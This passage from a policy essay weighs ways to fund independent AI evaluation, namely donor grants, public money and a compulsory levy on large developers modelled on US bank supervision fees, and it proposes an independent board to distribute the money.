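Donors have no model to sell, so their money is safer than a developer's in that respect. But a few donors provide much of it. In October 2026, Epoch AI received $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving, about 50 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it that month. Donors can also steer research without interfering in any single test, because evaluators know which subjects are likely to attract grants.

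Taxpayers could support an enclave for longer, and Parliament or Congress could protect its budget by law. Public money makes most sense for tests that involve secret knowledge and for basic research that no developer has much reason to fund. But it gives ministers influence, since they could quietly cut the enclave's budget. A multi-year grant would make that harder.

The remaining option is a compulsory levy on all large developers. American national banks pay for their supervision this way, through fees to the federal agency that examines them, and they cannot withhold the fees if they dislike an examiner's findings. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on AI audits, applies its strictest rules to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue. At 0.01 per cent of revenue, a developer at that threshold would owe $500,000, so four developers of that size could pay for the imaginary nonprofit's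 entire enclave.

A levy would remove the main problem with direct funding, which is that each developer chooses the evaluator it pays. It would also make rivals share the cost, so a developer that welcomed testing would not be at a disadvantage. Small developers could be exempt. But a levy needs legislation, and someone has to distribute the money. If a ministry did that, evaluators would depend on it, and if the developers did it together, they could favour lenient evaluators. An independent board could avoid both problems if neither the government nor the developers appointed most of its members and it published its reasons for each grant.
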